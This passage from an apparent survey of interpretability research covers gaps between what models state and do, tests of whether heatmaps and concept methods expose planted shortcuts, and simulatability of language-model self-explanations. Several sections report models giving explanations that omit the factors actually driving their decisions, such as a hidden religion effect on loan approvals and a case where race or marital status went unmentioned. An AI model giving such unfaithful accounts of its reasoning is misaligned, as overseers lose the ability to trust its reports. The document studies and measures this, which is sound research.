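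That seems to have happened in *Scaffolding the Strategist* (2026), which tested models on a classic economic problem about where competing sellers should locate. GPT-4.1-mini described a correct strategy about 30% of the time and almost never carried one out. Under one set of instructions, GPT-5-mini described a correct strategy and carried one out at the same rate, 25.9%, and the paper concludes that the gap between the two had closed. But its detailed results still list a gap of 14.8% for that condition. With 27 judgements per condition, that would mean four of the seven correct descriptions came with a wrong action, and so four of the seven correct actions came without a correct description.

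*Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs* (Saxena, Janzen and Maaß, 2026) tested three small open models on short stories about people. Llama 3.1, with 8 billion parameters, identified what a character knew or believed in 99.4% of cases but correctly predicted what the character would do in only 28.9%. Guessing between the two possible answers would have been right about half the time, so the model must have been following some other rule, perhaps one that ignored what the character did not know.

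A reminder of the character's mental state raised accuracy in predicting behaviour to 63.2%, and adding a brief round of training on an answered question from the same family of stories raised it to 69.7%. Help therefore brought out much of the ability, but not for every use of the same knowledge. Putting answered questions in the prompt instead raised accuracy in predicting behaviour to 66.0%, but accuracy in judging whether the behaviour was reasonable fell from 26.2% to 14.0%.

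Training can narrow the gap more permanently. In *CORE*, Gao, Xu and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4o to explain the concept behind each algebra textbook exercise it had got wrong. Its explanations were usually correct. For example, it could restate the Rational Root Theorem, which limits the fractions that can solve certain equations, but it went wrong when a question swapped the numerator and the denominator. The researchers then trained smaller models on quizzes about the textbook's concepts, in some versions adding the relevant definition when all of a model's attempts had failed. When tested without definitions, one 7-billion-parameter model gained up to 9.3 points on the textbook exercises and up to 9.6 on a separate set of theorem questions.

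To measure shallow understanding, they asked each quiz question four times with the options in different orders and gave credit only if all four answers were right. The same model's score fell from 74% to 46%. Someone who understood the concept would lose nothing, so the fall reveals a weakness. But four independent answers, each with a 74% chance of being right, would all be right only about 30% of the time, so the model was more consistent than the drop suggests.

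Sometimes the obstacle is carrying out a long procedure. According to the survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), models can write a correct algorithm for a problem and then make mistakes when they work through it themselves. Similarly, a schoolchild can know how to do long division and still lose track of a remainder. Having a separate program run the model's algorithm avoids such mistakes.

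Caution can also look like a gap between a model's reasoning and its answer. *A collective capability boundary in frontier large language models* (2026) examined treatment decisions for cancer patients. In 3.1% to 9.1% of cases, depending on the model, the correct option appeared in the reasoning but the model did not commit to it, often because it asked for more information. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had the smallest gap, mainly because it committed to an option more readily, though that option was often wrong.

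In longer tasks, a clearly stated decision can be a sign that the model will handle it well. *TwinLab-Bench* (2026) had models plan and run experiments in simulated laboratories. The models earned 87% of the available score on decisions they had stated in full in their plans, compared with 62% on decisions they had not mentioned. They still lost points on 11 of the fully stated decisions. They had carried out nine of these as planned but made mistakes in reading the results or writing the report.

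A model can also use grammatical rules that it cannot state. *Assessing the Impact of Language Disparity on Multilingual Linguistic Ability* (2026) tested models' knowledge of grammar in two ways, through the probabilities they assigned to sentences and through their answers to explicit questions about grammar. In the languages with the most training data, the smallest Gemma 3 model, before any training to follow instructions, was 47 percentage points more accurate on the probability test. For the largest, with 27 billion parameters, the difference was 7 points. Most native speakers cannot state the rules of their own grammar either, so a test that relied only on stated rules would underrate both the speakers and the models.

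## Whether highlighted features reveal an unsuspected shortcut

Testers can also measure which features influence a model's labels when its output includes no rule. In a well-known success of this approach, a heatmap highlighted the copyright mark on the horse pictures. One success doesn't show how often heatmaps would expose unsuspected shortcuts, or how often they would point to shortcuts the model doesn't use. *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) tested this by planting shortcuts in image classifiers and checking whether three kinds of explanation revealed them.

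### How the explanations work

The simplest feature attribution for a picture is the gradient of the label's score with respect to each pixel. SmoothGrad averages the gradients of many copies of the picture with random noise added. Guided Backpropagation works out the gradient layer by layer and drops negative values on the way. Integrated Gradients starts from a baseline, such as a black picture, and gradually turns it into the real one. Its attribution for feature *k* is

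(*x*ₖ − *b*ₖ) × the average gradient for feature *k* along the way,

where *x*ₖ is the feature's value in the real picture and *b*ₖ its value in the baseline.

These methods can disagree even about a simple model. Suppose a linear model has weights of 3 and 4 and receives feature values of 2 and 1, so its score is 3 × 2 + 4 × 1 = 10. The gradients are 3 and 4, which makes the second feature look more important. Integrated Gradients with a baseline of zero gives 6 and 4, so the first looks more important. Both are correct, because the gradient measures the effect of a small change in a feature, while Integrated Gradients measures how much of the score each feature accounts for.

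Other attribution methods need only the model's outputs. Occlusion hides one part of the input and records how much the score changes. LIME hides many random combinations of parts and fits a simple model to the results. Adebayo and colleagues cite a well-known case in which LIME showed that a classifier recognised wolves by the snow in the background.

A heatmap shows where the influential pixels are, but a person still has to work out what they represent. Concept activation methods start from a concept that the tester names, such as "hospital tag". The best-known one, TCAV, has four steps:

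1. Collect pictures that contain the concept and pictures that don't.
2. Run them through the network and record the activations, the numbers that one of its inner layers computes for each picture.
3. Train a simple classifier to separate the two groups of activations. Its weights form a direction *v*, the concept vector.
4. For a given label, compute the gradient *g* of the label's score with respect to the activations, and multiply it by *v* to get the sensitivity *g* · *v*.

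If *g* is (2, −1) and *v* is (0.6, 0.8), the sensitivity is 1.2 − 0.8 = 0.4, so a little more of the concept would raise the score.

The third kind of explanation ranks the training pictures by their estimated influence on the model's error for one new picture. If the new picture has a hospital tag and the most influential training pictures all have one too, the model may be relying on the tag.

### A tag, a stripe and a blur

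Adebayo and colleagues used three tasks: estimating a child's stage of development from a hand X-ray, grading arthritis from a knee X-ray, and recognising ten breeds of dog. They altered the training pictures of one class by adding a hospital tag or a striped pattern, or by blurring the background.

The researchers edited pictures to confirm whether each model depended on a planted feature. They took pictures that lacked the feature and that the model did not assign to a chosen class, added the feature, and measured the share that the model then moved to that class. This share is the spurious score. They counted models that scored above 0.85 as spurious and models that scored below 0.1 for every feature and class as normal. They therefore knew which models used a shortcut before they computed any explanations.

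They then compared heatmaps using a measure of visual similarity on which identical pictures score 1 and random ones score close to 0. They describe 0.2 to 0.4 as weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate and anything above 0.75 as high. The results for the tag on hand X-rays were:

| Measure | Heatmaps compared | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated Gradients | Guided Backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
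| Known signal | Spurious model on a tagged picture, and an ideal map that highlights only the tag | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| Cause for concern | Spurious and normal models on an untagged picture | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.75 |
| False alarm | Spurious and normal models on a tagged picture | 0.51 | 0.55 | 0.53 | 0.68 |

A high value is good only in the first row. In the second row, it means that an inspector looking at untagged pictures gets no warning, and in the third, it means that a normal model looks like a spurious one.

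When the picture contained a tag, the spurious model's heatmap highlighted it, so an inspector who already suspected the tag could confirm it. But normal models' heatmaps often highlighted the tag too. On the dog pictures, the gradient maps of normal models resembled the ideal map slightly more (0.76) than those of spurious models did (0.71), so an inspector using them could have mistaken a normal model for a spurious one. None of the attribution methods reliably revealed the blur, even to someone looking for it.

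TCAV detected the tag and the stripe when the researchers tested for them by name, but it did poorly on the blur. It was also less prone to false alarms. Its scores for medically relevant concepts, such as the wrist, did not distinguish spurious models from normal ones, so an inspector who tested only those concepts would have missed the shortcut. Ranking the training pictures worked if the inspector started with a picture that contained the planted feature.

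### What 200 people concluded

Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people whether they would recommend a dog breed classifier for use, on a scale from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). About half had trained a machine learning model before. The researchers warned one randomly chosen group about possible spurious signals and did not warn the other. The median ratings were:

| Explanation shown | Not warned, normal model | Not warned, spurious model | Warned, normal model | Warned, spurious model |
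|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training pictures | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Only people who had been warned and saw TCAV scores gave the spurious model a median rating below the middle of the scale. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that none of the methods was effective for people who did not know what to look for. That is a little too harsh on SmoothGrad and TCAV, because unwarned people who saw either one rated the spurious model one point lower than the normal one. Still, a median rating of 3 would probably not stop a hospital from using a model. The influential training pictures seem to have made people doubt both models equally.

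### Information that people cannot see

Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022) replied the same year with *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, which replaced the human inspector with a second classifier, the detector. For each of three planted features (a small square, a stripe and random noise), they trained 100 spurious and 100 normal models to recognise simple shapes. They trained the detector on explanations from 70 models of each kind, then tested whether it could tell from a single explanation if one of the remaining 60 models was spurious. The Explainer Divergence Score is the detector's accuracy on this test, so 50% is chance level.

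On one collection of shapes, the detector was right for 72% to 83% of heatmaps, 80% to 89% of lists of influential training pictures and 71% to 74% of concept-based explanations. On another, it was right for 99% to 100% of heatmaps, and was almost as accurate when the picture lacked the planted feature and belonged to an unrelated class, although people could see nothing suspicious in such heatmaps.

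These results are compatible with the user study, since explanations can differ systematically in ways that people don't notice. The detector had also learned from 140 labelled models, half of which relied on the feature it was looking for. To build such a detector, a hospital would first have to suspect the tag and then train many models with and without it. It would be more useful to know whether a detector trained on stripes can recognise a model that relies on a square. The detector may also have picked up some other side effect of training on altered pictures, particularly where it succeeded on unrelated pictures.

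The two papers do conflict over how to measure an explanation's quality. Cardozo and colleagues made ideal heatmaps, which highlighted the planted stripe exactly when they should, and heatmaps of noise. On the cause-for-concern measure, the ideal maps scored 0.991 and the noise 0.996, so the measure barely distinguished a perfect method from a useless one. The detector scored 82% with the ideal maps and 51% with the noise.

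This criticism is persuasive. The values of 0.35 to 0.39 for hand X-rays are also hard to interpret. They mean that the heatmaps of spurious and normal models differed, but an inspector would need to know how much the heatmaps of two normal models differ to tell whether that difference was a warning. The finding that people rarely rejected spurious models doesn't depend on this measure.

### Writing down the expected evidence first

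Inspectors can avoid guessing the shortcut if they first decide what a competent model should rely on, then check whether the model relies on something else. *Machine Reading, Fast and Slow* (2022) did this for five BERT-family text models that answered questions about short passages, including which of two films came out earlier. A careful reader would interpret the question, find both release dates and compare them. The word "earlier" should therefore affect the model's answer more than incidental words in the question do, and replacing it with "later" should change the answer to the other film.

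The table's first three columns give the percentage overlap between the model's answers and the correct ones. The last two show how often the comparison word had a significantly higher attribution than the incidental words, apparently counting only questions the model answered correctly both before and after the edit.

| Model | Original questions | Reversed questions | Reversed with words not seen in training | Expected word stands out: Integrated Gradients | Expected word stands out: occlusion |
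|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa-large | 99.4 | 98.9 | 77.2 | 33.8% | 67.0% |
| BERT-large | 98.9 | 93.1 | 68.7 | 34.1% | 65.9% |
| BERT-base | 98.4 | 91.8 | 58.1 | 83.8% | 69.0% |
| BERT-medium | 97.4 | 96.5 | 64.4 | 82.2% | 42.0% |
| BERT-small | 68.2 | 45.3 | 57.1 | 86.3% | 16.3% |

All but the smallest model handled the reversed questions well, which suggests that they used the comparison word. But their scores fell by 22 to 34 points when the reversed question used an unfamiliar word. *Machine Reading, Fast and Slow* concludes that they had learned particular words rather than the general idea of comparison.

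The edits were more informative than the attributions, which would not have settled the matter. Integrated Gradients showed the worst model relying on the expected word most often, while occlusion showed it doing so least often. Integrated Gradients may be unreliable here, or this model, the smallest, may really have depended too heavily on a few common words such as "earlier".

The models did worse on questions that required working out whom a word like "he" refers to. After edits that changed the correct answer, RoBERTa-large fell from 92.0 to 70.7 and BERT-small from 67.2 to 29.4, which shows that the models often departed from the expected reasoning. To find out what they did instead, the researchers tried simple rules, such as picking a name from the sentence most similar to the question. The best rule scored only 21.5 on the full set of such questions, against 50.9 for the smallest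 model, so the models must have used something better. Writing down the expected evidence can thus reveal that something is wrong without identifying the shortcut.

### Watermarks that stand out in any model

More recent work makes the false alarms look worse. In *Feature salience*, Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) trained networks to tell cats from dogs under three conditions. A translucent watermark appeared on 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats in the first condition, on half of each in the second, so that it carried no information, and on none of the training pictures in the third. Models from the first condition did rely on the watermark, since the chance that they scored a random dog above a random cat fell from 92% to 79% when it became equally common on both.

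The researchers then computed heatmaps with five attribution methods. In all three conditions, the watermarked area received about twice the average importance when the watermark was present and about the average when it was absent. The watermark's presence or absence explained 45% to 67% of the variation in the area's importance. Whether the watermark had been informative in training explained only 2% to 3% when the first two conditions were compared. The watermark received the most importance in models trained without watermarks. A simple edge-detection filter, which uses no information from any classifier, also highlighted it.

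This weakens the usual account of the horse pictures, because a bright copyright mark in a heatmap could reflect how visible the mark is. Erasing and pasting the mark gave better evidence. However, the neural network's heatmap of the same horse picture highlighted the horse, so attributions sometimes depend on the model. Clark and colleagues also ignored whether each pixel counted for or against a label, and their models relied only partly on the watermark. A signed heatmap of a model that relied on it completely might have revealed more.

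A heatmap can miss a shortcut when the feature the model relies on is absent from the picture. In *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025), a network learned to recognise sheep by a coloured patch and mistook sheep without the patch for cows. A standard heatmap could not highlight the missing patch, but tracing the mistake to regions of the training pictures revealed it. Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026), in *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, found a similar asymmetry for features inside a language model. Attribution located sentiment that the researchers had inserted into a text well above chance (0.79, where 0.5 is guessing), but not sentiment they had deleted (0.52).

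The choice of method also depends on the model. *Does Explainability Transfer?* (2026) compared 13 attribution methods on eight image networks and found that rankings from convolutional networks, the older design, do not reliably carry over to the transformers that have largely replaced them. For text, *Short-circuiting Shortcuts* (Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens, 2025) planted actors' names as shortcuts in film reviews for GPT-2, a small language model from 2019. LIME separated the planted names from random ones better than Integrated Gradients did. This test again involved a shortcut the researchers already knew about, since they compared only the scores of names.

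### Finding the suspect automatically

One way to look for unknown shortcuts is to combine many explanations. Lapuschkin and colleagues' SpRAy groups similar heatmaps so that a person can inspect each group instead of each picture. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (Delzer and Bender, 2026) found that SpRAy works poorly when the features are complex or when the shortcut fails on very few examples.

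In *Uncovering shortcut learning in audio classifiers by discovering recurring concepts*, Bolaños, Ferrer and Fuentes (2026) turned the highlighted parts of sound clips into words. They kept the most influential tenth of each clip, had six audio models describe it, and had a language model extract concepts that recurred across 30 clips of a class. Four of their five classifiers had learned a planted shortcut. The method clearly identified three of these shortcuts, such as laughter for a classifier that was supposed to recognise applause. For the fourth, wind, it produced only "continuous sound".

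The method improves on TCAV because an inspector would not have had to think of laughter first. But the clips used to explain the clean applause classifier contained no laughter, so the absence of laughter from that classifier's concepts proves little. The fifth classifier is a better control. Its dog recordings also contained clocks, but it had not learned to use them, and they did not appear among its concepts. The method did list "beep" and "explosion" as concepts for the clean applause classifier, and an inspector might have wasted time investigating them.

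In *Bias Leaves a Gradient Trail*, Vitry, Edgeworth and colleagues (2026) split an image classifier's activations into recurring patterns and examined its mistakes. A network is probably using the background to identify waterbirds if correcting the ones it misses usually means adding a "sea background" pattern, and correcting its false reports usually means removing that pattern. The method found this shortcut without prior information about it, and suppressing the suspicious patterns raised accuracy on the worst-affected group by up to 17.9 percentage points. The results were much less clear for a hair-colour classifier that used gender, where no pattern matched gender closely. The method also needs labelled images that the network misclassifies, which may be scarce if the shortcut almost always works.

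In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) used a language model instead of highlighted features to guess which attributes might affect decisions, after it had read 30 job, loan or university applications. Other models then wrote paired versions of many applications, one with more of a guessed attribute and one with less. The researchers tested seven language models, mostly from 2025, counting how often the decision changed in each direction and correcting for the number of guesses. They reported an attribute only if the tested model had rarely given it as a reason.

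Claude Sonnet 4, for example, approved loans 3.7 percentage points more often when an applicant belonged to a minority religion. It cited religion in only 12.4% of the cases where the decision changed. An effect this small would be very hard to notice by reading explanations one at a time. The method also found preferences that earlier manual studies had not covered, such as one for Spanish speakers in hiring. A person still has to decide whether such an attribute is irrelevant to the job, and the method can find only attributes that a language model proposes.

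## Judging an explanation by how well it predicts the model

One test works for an explanation of any kind, whether it is a stated rule, a highlighted sentence or a list of suspicious concepts. If the explanation is right about how the model decides, it should help someone predict what the model will do next. Simulatability is how well an observer who has an explanation can predict the model's answers to related inputs. The full procedure has four steps:

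1. A model answers a question and explains its answer.
2. An observer sees the question and the answer, but not the explanation, and predicts how the model will answer a related question.
3. The observer predicts again, this time with the explanation.
4. The researchers put the related question to the model and check both predictions.

The observer can be a person or another language model, and has to predict the answer that the model being explained will give, even if that answer is wrong.

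### Predictions without a baseline

Chen, Zhong and colleagues ran an early version without the second step in *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (2023). In their example, GPT-4 answered that a BLT, a bacon sandwich, is hard to get in Casablanca because Morocco is a Muslim-majority country where people do not commonly eat pork. Given that explanation, a reader would expect the same answer about pork belly, but GPT-4 answered that pork belly is not hard to find there.

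For each explanation, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote several follow-up questions. People judged what answer, if any, the explanation implied, and the researchers dropped questions for which it implied none. On yes-or-no questions that require several facts, the implied answer matched the model's real answer about 77% of the time for GPT-3.5 and 81% to 84% for GPT-4. The match rate had almost no correlation (0.01) with how plausible people found the explanation.

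A match rate of 80% is hard to interpret without knowing how well an observer would do without the explanations. If a model answers yes to 80% of the follow-up questions, an observer who always guesses yes will also match it 80% of the time. The explanations did contain some information, because the match rate fell from 83% to 38% when Chen and colleagues made the models write explanations supporting the answer they had not given.

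The follow-up questions were also a problem, since language models wrote them to suit the explanation. Some tested the model's general knowledge more than its reasoning. In one sample, the model's explanation puts a hummingbird at about 2 grams and a pea at about 1 gram, and the observer must predict whether the model would answer that a pea balances a dollar bill. The model's answer depends on the weight it would assign to a dollar bill.

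### Inserting a word

Another approach is to change the input slightly and check whether the explanation mentions the change. In *Faithfulness Tests for Natural Language Explanations*, Atanasova, Camburu and colleagues (2023) trained small language models to give a label and an explanation, then inserted words into the input until the label changed. If the new explanation mentioned none of the inserted words, they counted it as unfaithful.

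In one sentence pair, the premise described a man in a black suit and the hypothesis was "A tall person in a suit". The model answered "neutral", with the explanation that not all men are tall. When the researchers changed "suit" to "blue suit" in the hypothesis, the model switched to "contradiction". The new answer is reasonable because the suit is black, but the model's explanation was that a man is not a tall person.

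Atanasova and colleagues tried several insertions on each input and found at least one such failure for 31% to 59% of inputs, depending on the model and dataset. These percentages count inputs with any failure, so they don't measure the share of explanations that are unfaithful.

A model can pass this test by repeating the whole input as its explanation, because the explanation then mentions every inserted word. *The Probabilities Also Matter* (Siegel, Heess and colleagues, 2024) therefore measures the correlation between how much an inserted word shifts the model's probabilities and whether the explanation mentions it, so a model scores well only if its explanations leave out words that did not matter. On a dataset of common-sense questions, explanations by Llama 2 models failed the original test 24% to 32% of the time, less often than on the other two datasets. But the correlation was at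 most 0.08, because the explanations repeated much of the question. On sentence pairs, the correlation reached 0.41.

*Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale* (Siegel, Heess and colleagues, 2025) later showed that the correlation depends on which words testers insert as well as on the explanations. Suppose a model's explanations mention 80% of the inserted words that change its label and 40% of those that don't. In a simplified version of the test, which records only whether the label changed, the correlation is 0.41 if half of the insertions change the label and 0.18 if one in twenty does. Random insertions rarely change a label, so the lower figure is closer to what testers will see in practice. The paper proposes a score that avoids this problem, and larger models generally did better on it.

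Inserting a single word can also have effects that nobody would think to ask about. In one case, Qwen 2.5 gave a probability of almost 100% that a text left open whether an older man was outdoors. After Siegel and colleagues inserted "greyish" before "building", it gave a 94% probability that he was outdoors. The model's explanation failed the test because it did not mention "greyish". But a doctor or an employer would care more about how a model responds to differences between real cases.

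### Measuring the gain on existing cases

In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, Mayne and colleagues ran all four steps with 18 models from the Qwen 3, Gemma 3, GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 families. The models made binary decisions on seven datasets. They predicted whether a patient had heart disease or diabetes, whether a breast cancer had returned, whether an employee would leave, whether someone earned more than $50,000 in 1994, and whether a bank customer had opened a savings product. They also chose whom a self-driving car with failed brakes should spare. Five language models served as observers.

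For the related question, the researchers picked another record from the same dataset that differed in at most two features, after grouping numbers such as ages into bands. Editing one feature at a time can produce impossible cases, such as a woman in her thirties who went through menopause at 40 or later. Using existing records mostly avoids this, though the employee records are synthetic and a program generated the driving dilemmas. The researchers used 1,000 pairs from each of seven datasets, or 7,000 in all.

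The score is the normalized simulatability gain, the share of the possible improvement that the explanations deliver:

NSG = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If explanations raise an observer's accuracy from 0.75 to 0.82, the gain is 0.07 out of a possible 0.25, for a score of 0.28. The same gain starting from 0.60 would score only 0.175. A score of 1 means the observer predicts perfectly with the explanations, and a negative score means the explanations make the predictions worse.

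Every model's explanations helped on average. The observers predicted 64% to 75% of answers correctly without explanations, depending on the model, and 70% to 82% with them. The normalized gain ranged from 11.0% for the smallest Qwen 3 model to 36.5% for Gemma 3 4B. It rose steadily with size among the Qwen 3 models but showed no clear trend among the proprietary ones.

A 2025 study by some of the same authors found that models could rarely write the smallest change that would alter their own answer. The task here is easier, because the observer only has to choose between two answers for a given record. The gain may also be specific to this kind of task, since *Would this change your answer?* (2026) found no gain when models explained unusual behaviour on open-ended prompts.

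The gain from explanations depends on which model is the observer. Explanations raised Qwen3-32B's accuracy as an observer from 65.0% to 76.9%, but Gemini 3 Flash's only from 79.4% to 84.2%. Part of the difference is that weaker observers expected too many changes. When a model had given the same answer to both records, Qwen3-32B wrongly predicted a change 39% of the time without the explanation and 20% of the time with it. Some of the gain therefore comes from correcting this bias, and a better observer would benefit less from the explanations.

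The score also depends on the subject. The average was 42.8% for diabetes and 6.0% for the driving dilemmas, where some small models' explanations made predictions of their behavior less accurate. Gemma 3 12B scored −30% on the dilemmas.

### Borrowed explanations

An explanation might help observers predict a model only because it points out which features usually matter, which any competent model could do. Mayne and colleagues tested this by replacing each explanation with one from a different family's model that gave the same answer. In all five families, observers predicted the model better with its own explanation, by 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points of normalized gain.

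In one example, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both predicted that a saleswoman would soon leave her job. GPT-5.2 mainly cited her short time at the company, while Claude cited her low salary and entry-level position given her age and degree. In the related record, the woman had a higher degree and had been at the company for three to five years. GPT-5.2 now predicted that she would stay, while Claude still predicted that she would leave. All five observers predicted each model's new answer correctly when given that model's explanation, and wrongly when given the other model's.

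The researchers conclude that models have privileged access to their own decision-making. The advantage is real but small. For the GPT-5 models, the normalized gain was 35.9% with their own explanations and 31.7% with another model's, so a model that had no access to GPT-5's decision process could still provide nearly nine-tenths of the benefit. In the other families, the share was even higher.

The rest may not require a model to observe its own processing either. A model that only gave its opinion about why people leave jobs would have the same advantage, because that opinion is likely to shape its next answer.

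### When every observer is wrong

Mayne and colleagues call an explanation highly misleading if all five observers predict wrongly after reading it. This happened in 5.8% to 15.1% of cases across the ten models for which they list the figure. The term may be too strong for some of these explanations, since the definition does not require that any observer would have predicted correctly without the explanation.

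GPT-5.2's traffic dilemma, in which it swerved against its stated principle once the men and women had changed places, was one such case. Claude Opus 4.5 did the same. In the full version, the four men were inside the car, which was heading for a concrete barrier, and the four women were crossing on a red signal. GPT-5.2 wrote that keeping to the current path is generally preferable to swerving into people. (The paper's main text attributes the phrase about "not taking active measures" to GPT-5.2, but in the full transcripts it appears in Claude's answer.)

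Each model answered each version only once, which is not enough to establish that both were protecting women. A model that was almost equally likely to give either answer could have switched by chance.

Chance explains only part of the overall error. The researchers asked two models the questions repeatedly and calculated how well an observer would do by always predicting the model's most common answer to each question. For Gemma 3 27B, that observer would reach a normalized gain of 91.0%, compared with 34.9% using the model's explanations. For Qwen3-32B, the figures were 77.8% and 35.6%.

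In another case, Claude Sonnet 4.5 predicted that a white woman who had never married earned more than $50,000. It gave her job as an executive as the main reason and did not mention race or marital status. It predicted the opposite for a divorced Black woman with the same job, age and education. A tester would want to find this omission, but race and marital status both changed, so the pair does not show which one mattered. Across all the income records, changes in race, sex or age did not make highly misleading explanations more likely, but changes in education and occupation did.

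### People gained less than language models

All the observers in that study were language models. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (2026) also recruited 28 people, who predicted GPT-4's answers to follow-up questions before and after reading its explanations. Their accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4%, a normalized gain of about 5%. Their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale.

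People became much surer of their predictions while making almost as many mistakes, which is worrying. The researchers acknowledge that the sample was too small to measure small effects well, so the true gain in accuracy could be somewhat larger or zero.

The participants' comments suggest that they predicted best when the explanation stated a criterion that also applied to the follow-up question. Persuasive details sometimes misled them. One participant read that mail carriers have a safer job than some others and wrongly predicted that GPT-4 would call police work dangerous.

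Language models gained far more in the same study. A weaker judge model improved by about 30 percentage points on average and a stronger one by about 15. These figures may overstate how much the explanations helped, because the judges could decline to guess and the researchers seem to have counted that as an error. If so, an explanation that only made a judge guess more often would raise the judge's accuracy. On the questions that people also answered, the judge's predictions matched theirs only about 60% of the time, so a gain for a language model is weak evidence that a person would benefit.

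The results also depended on how the researchers made the follow-up questions. People improved by six points when the follow-up added relevant facts to the original question, but they got slightly worse on follow-ups written by GPT-3.5.

### Written reasons and highlighted sentences

Researchers can use simulatability to compare very different kinds of explanation. In *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, Hong and Roth (2026) compared reasons that models wrote themselves with feature attributions turned into sentences. Three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters answered questions about short passages. Hong and Roth hid parts of each passage to find the most influential part, then put it into a fixed template, such as "The model mainly relies on the following sentences".

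The observer, GPT-5 mini, had to predict the model's answer to another question about the same passage. The table gives the change in the percentage of exactly correct predictions over 1,204 pairs of questions.

| Explanation | Llama 3 8B | Mistral 7B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step-by-step reasoning before the answer | +24.0 | +18.4 | +22.3 |
| Most influential sentence | +16.9 | +9.9 | +14.7 |
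| Reasons written after the answer | +3.2 | +2.8 | +4.5 |
| Attribution reworded by a language model | +1.7 | +2.2 | +2.4 |
| Most influential word | −0.3 | −1.1 | +0.6 |

Single words did not help observers, which suggests that a highlighted word is of little use without its context. Reworded attributions were more fluent but less helpful than the plain template with a whole sentence.

The researchers conclude that most of the large gain from step-by-step reasoning comes from information about the task, with a smaller part specific to the model. In one example, the reasoning noted that the passage mentioned an Office of Western Medicine but no Office of Eastern Medicine. The follow-up question asked when the Office of Eastern Medicine was founded, so the reasoning practically supplied the answer. When the observer used Llama's reasoning to predict the other two models, the gain was still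 18.2 points on average.

Other studies did not find the same advantage. Neither Chen and colleagues nor Hong and Roth, whose study used human participants, found a clear difference between reasoning written before the answer and reasons written after it. Mayne and colleagues found that the short explanations Qwen 3 models wrote for users were more useful than their reasoning traces, which were about five times as long. The best format probably depends on whether the observer is missing facts about the input or needs to know how the model weighs facts the observer already has.

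### An accurate account of the wrong rule

None of these scores uses the true label, so a model that relies on a shortcut will score well if its explanation describes the shortcut. Suppose a language model that can read images labels the invented knee X-rays by the tag alone, and its explanation is that it looks for the tag. An observer who knows about knees sees an arthritic joint with a tag, which the model has labelled "arthritis", and has to predict the model's new label after a tester removes the tag. Without the explanation, the observer will probably expect "arthritis" again and be wrong, but with it, the observer will correctly predict "healthy". If this happened on all 475 pictures, the observer's accuracy would rise from 0 to 1, and the normalized gain would be 1, the highest possible score.

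A model that read the joint correctly would answer "arthritis" both times. The observer would have predicted that without an explanation, so an explanation couldn't improve the prediction and the formula would divide zero by zero. On these pictures, the formula gives a perfect score to the model that ignores the joint but no score to the one that understands the task.

Mayne and colleagues' results also show that giving predictive explanations is different from giving correct answers. The last column below covers only the six datasets with true answers, so it excludes the driving dilemmas.

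| Model | Normalized gain | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 36.5% | 52.6% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 34.9% | 49.5% |
| GPT-5.2 | 34.7% | 67.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 28.4% | 65.8% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 28.4% | 67.2% |

Gemma 3 4B had the most predictive explanations of all 18 models, but its answers were hardly more accurate than chance. The low accuracy does not prove that it misunderstood the tasks, since no model did well and the records leave out much of what determines whether someone falls ill or resigns. But a user could not have detected the low accuracy from the model's simulatability score.

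The models' own confidence was similarly misleading. Explanations raised the observers' accuracy by 11.9 percentage points when the models reported high confidence, and by 4.5 points when they reported low confidence. Yet 57% of the high-confidence answers were correct, compared with 68% of the low-confidence ones, which were rare.

A tester therefore has to compare the content of a predictive explanation with the intended rule, and the same content can be acceptable for one task but not another. In the income case, Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote that women in 1994 earned about 72 to 76 cents for every dollar men earned, and treated this as a reason to doubt that the woman had a high income. That is relevant to guessing incomes in an old census. If the model gave the same reason when deciding on loans for a bank, the explanation might be just as predictive, but it would show that the model was using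 sex, which the bank's rule excludes.

If the explanation matches the intended rule, a high score is some evidence that the model follows that rule on similar cases. But even with explanations, the observers mispredicted at least 17% of each model's answers. Some of those errors may come from a feature that the explanation leaves out, such as race or marital status in the income case. A tester can check this only by changing that feature alone.

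## How comprehension, self-prediction and internal mechanism come apart

A model may label inputs correctly, predict its own labels correctly, or have an internal mechanism that researchers can describe accurately, but none of these guarantees the others. The evidence usually supports more than one interpretation, so a tester needs another observation to decide between them.

### A good edit that leaves the label unchanged

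Suppose a language model labels film reviews by the rating at the end, and a tester asks it to rewrite a positive review so that it would label the review negative. The model turns the praise into complaints but keeps the "8/10". Most readers would call the new review negative, but the model labels it positive in a fresh conversation.

The model may have misjudged itself, expecting the complaints to make its label negative. Or it may have written what people would call a negative review without considering its own label. The tester can check by showing it the edited review and asking which label it would give in a fresh conversation. If it answers "negative", it is wrong about itself, whereas if it answers "positive", it can predict its own label but carried out the request badly.

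In both cases the model can write a negative review but labels one as positive. Deleting the rating would help show why. If the label then changes to negative, the model can use the complaints, and the rating had outweighed them. If the label stays positive, the model apparently labels this review without using the information about complaints that it uses to write them.

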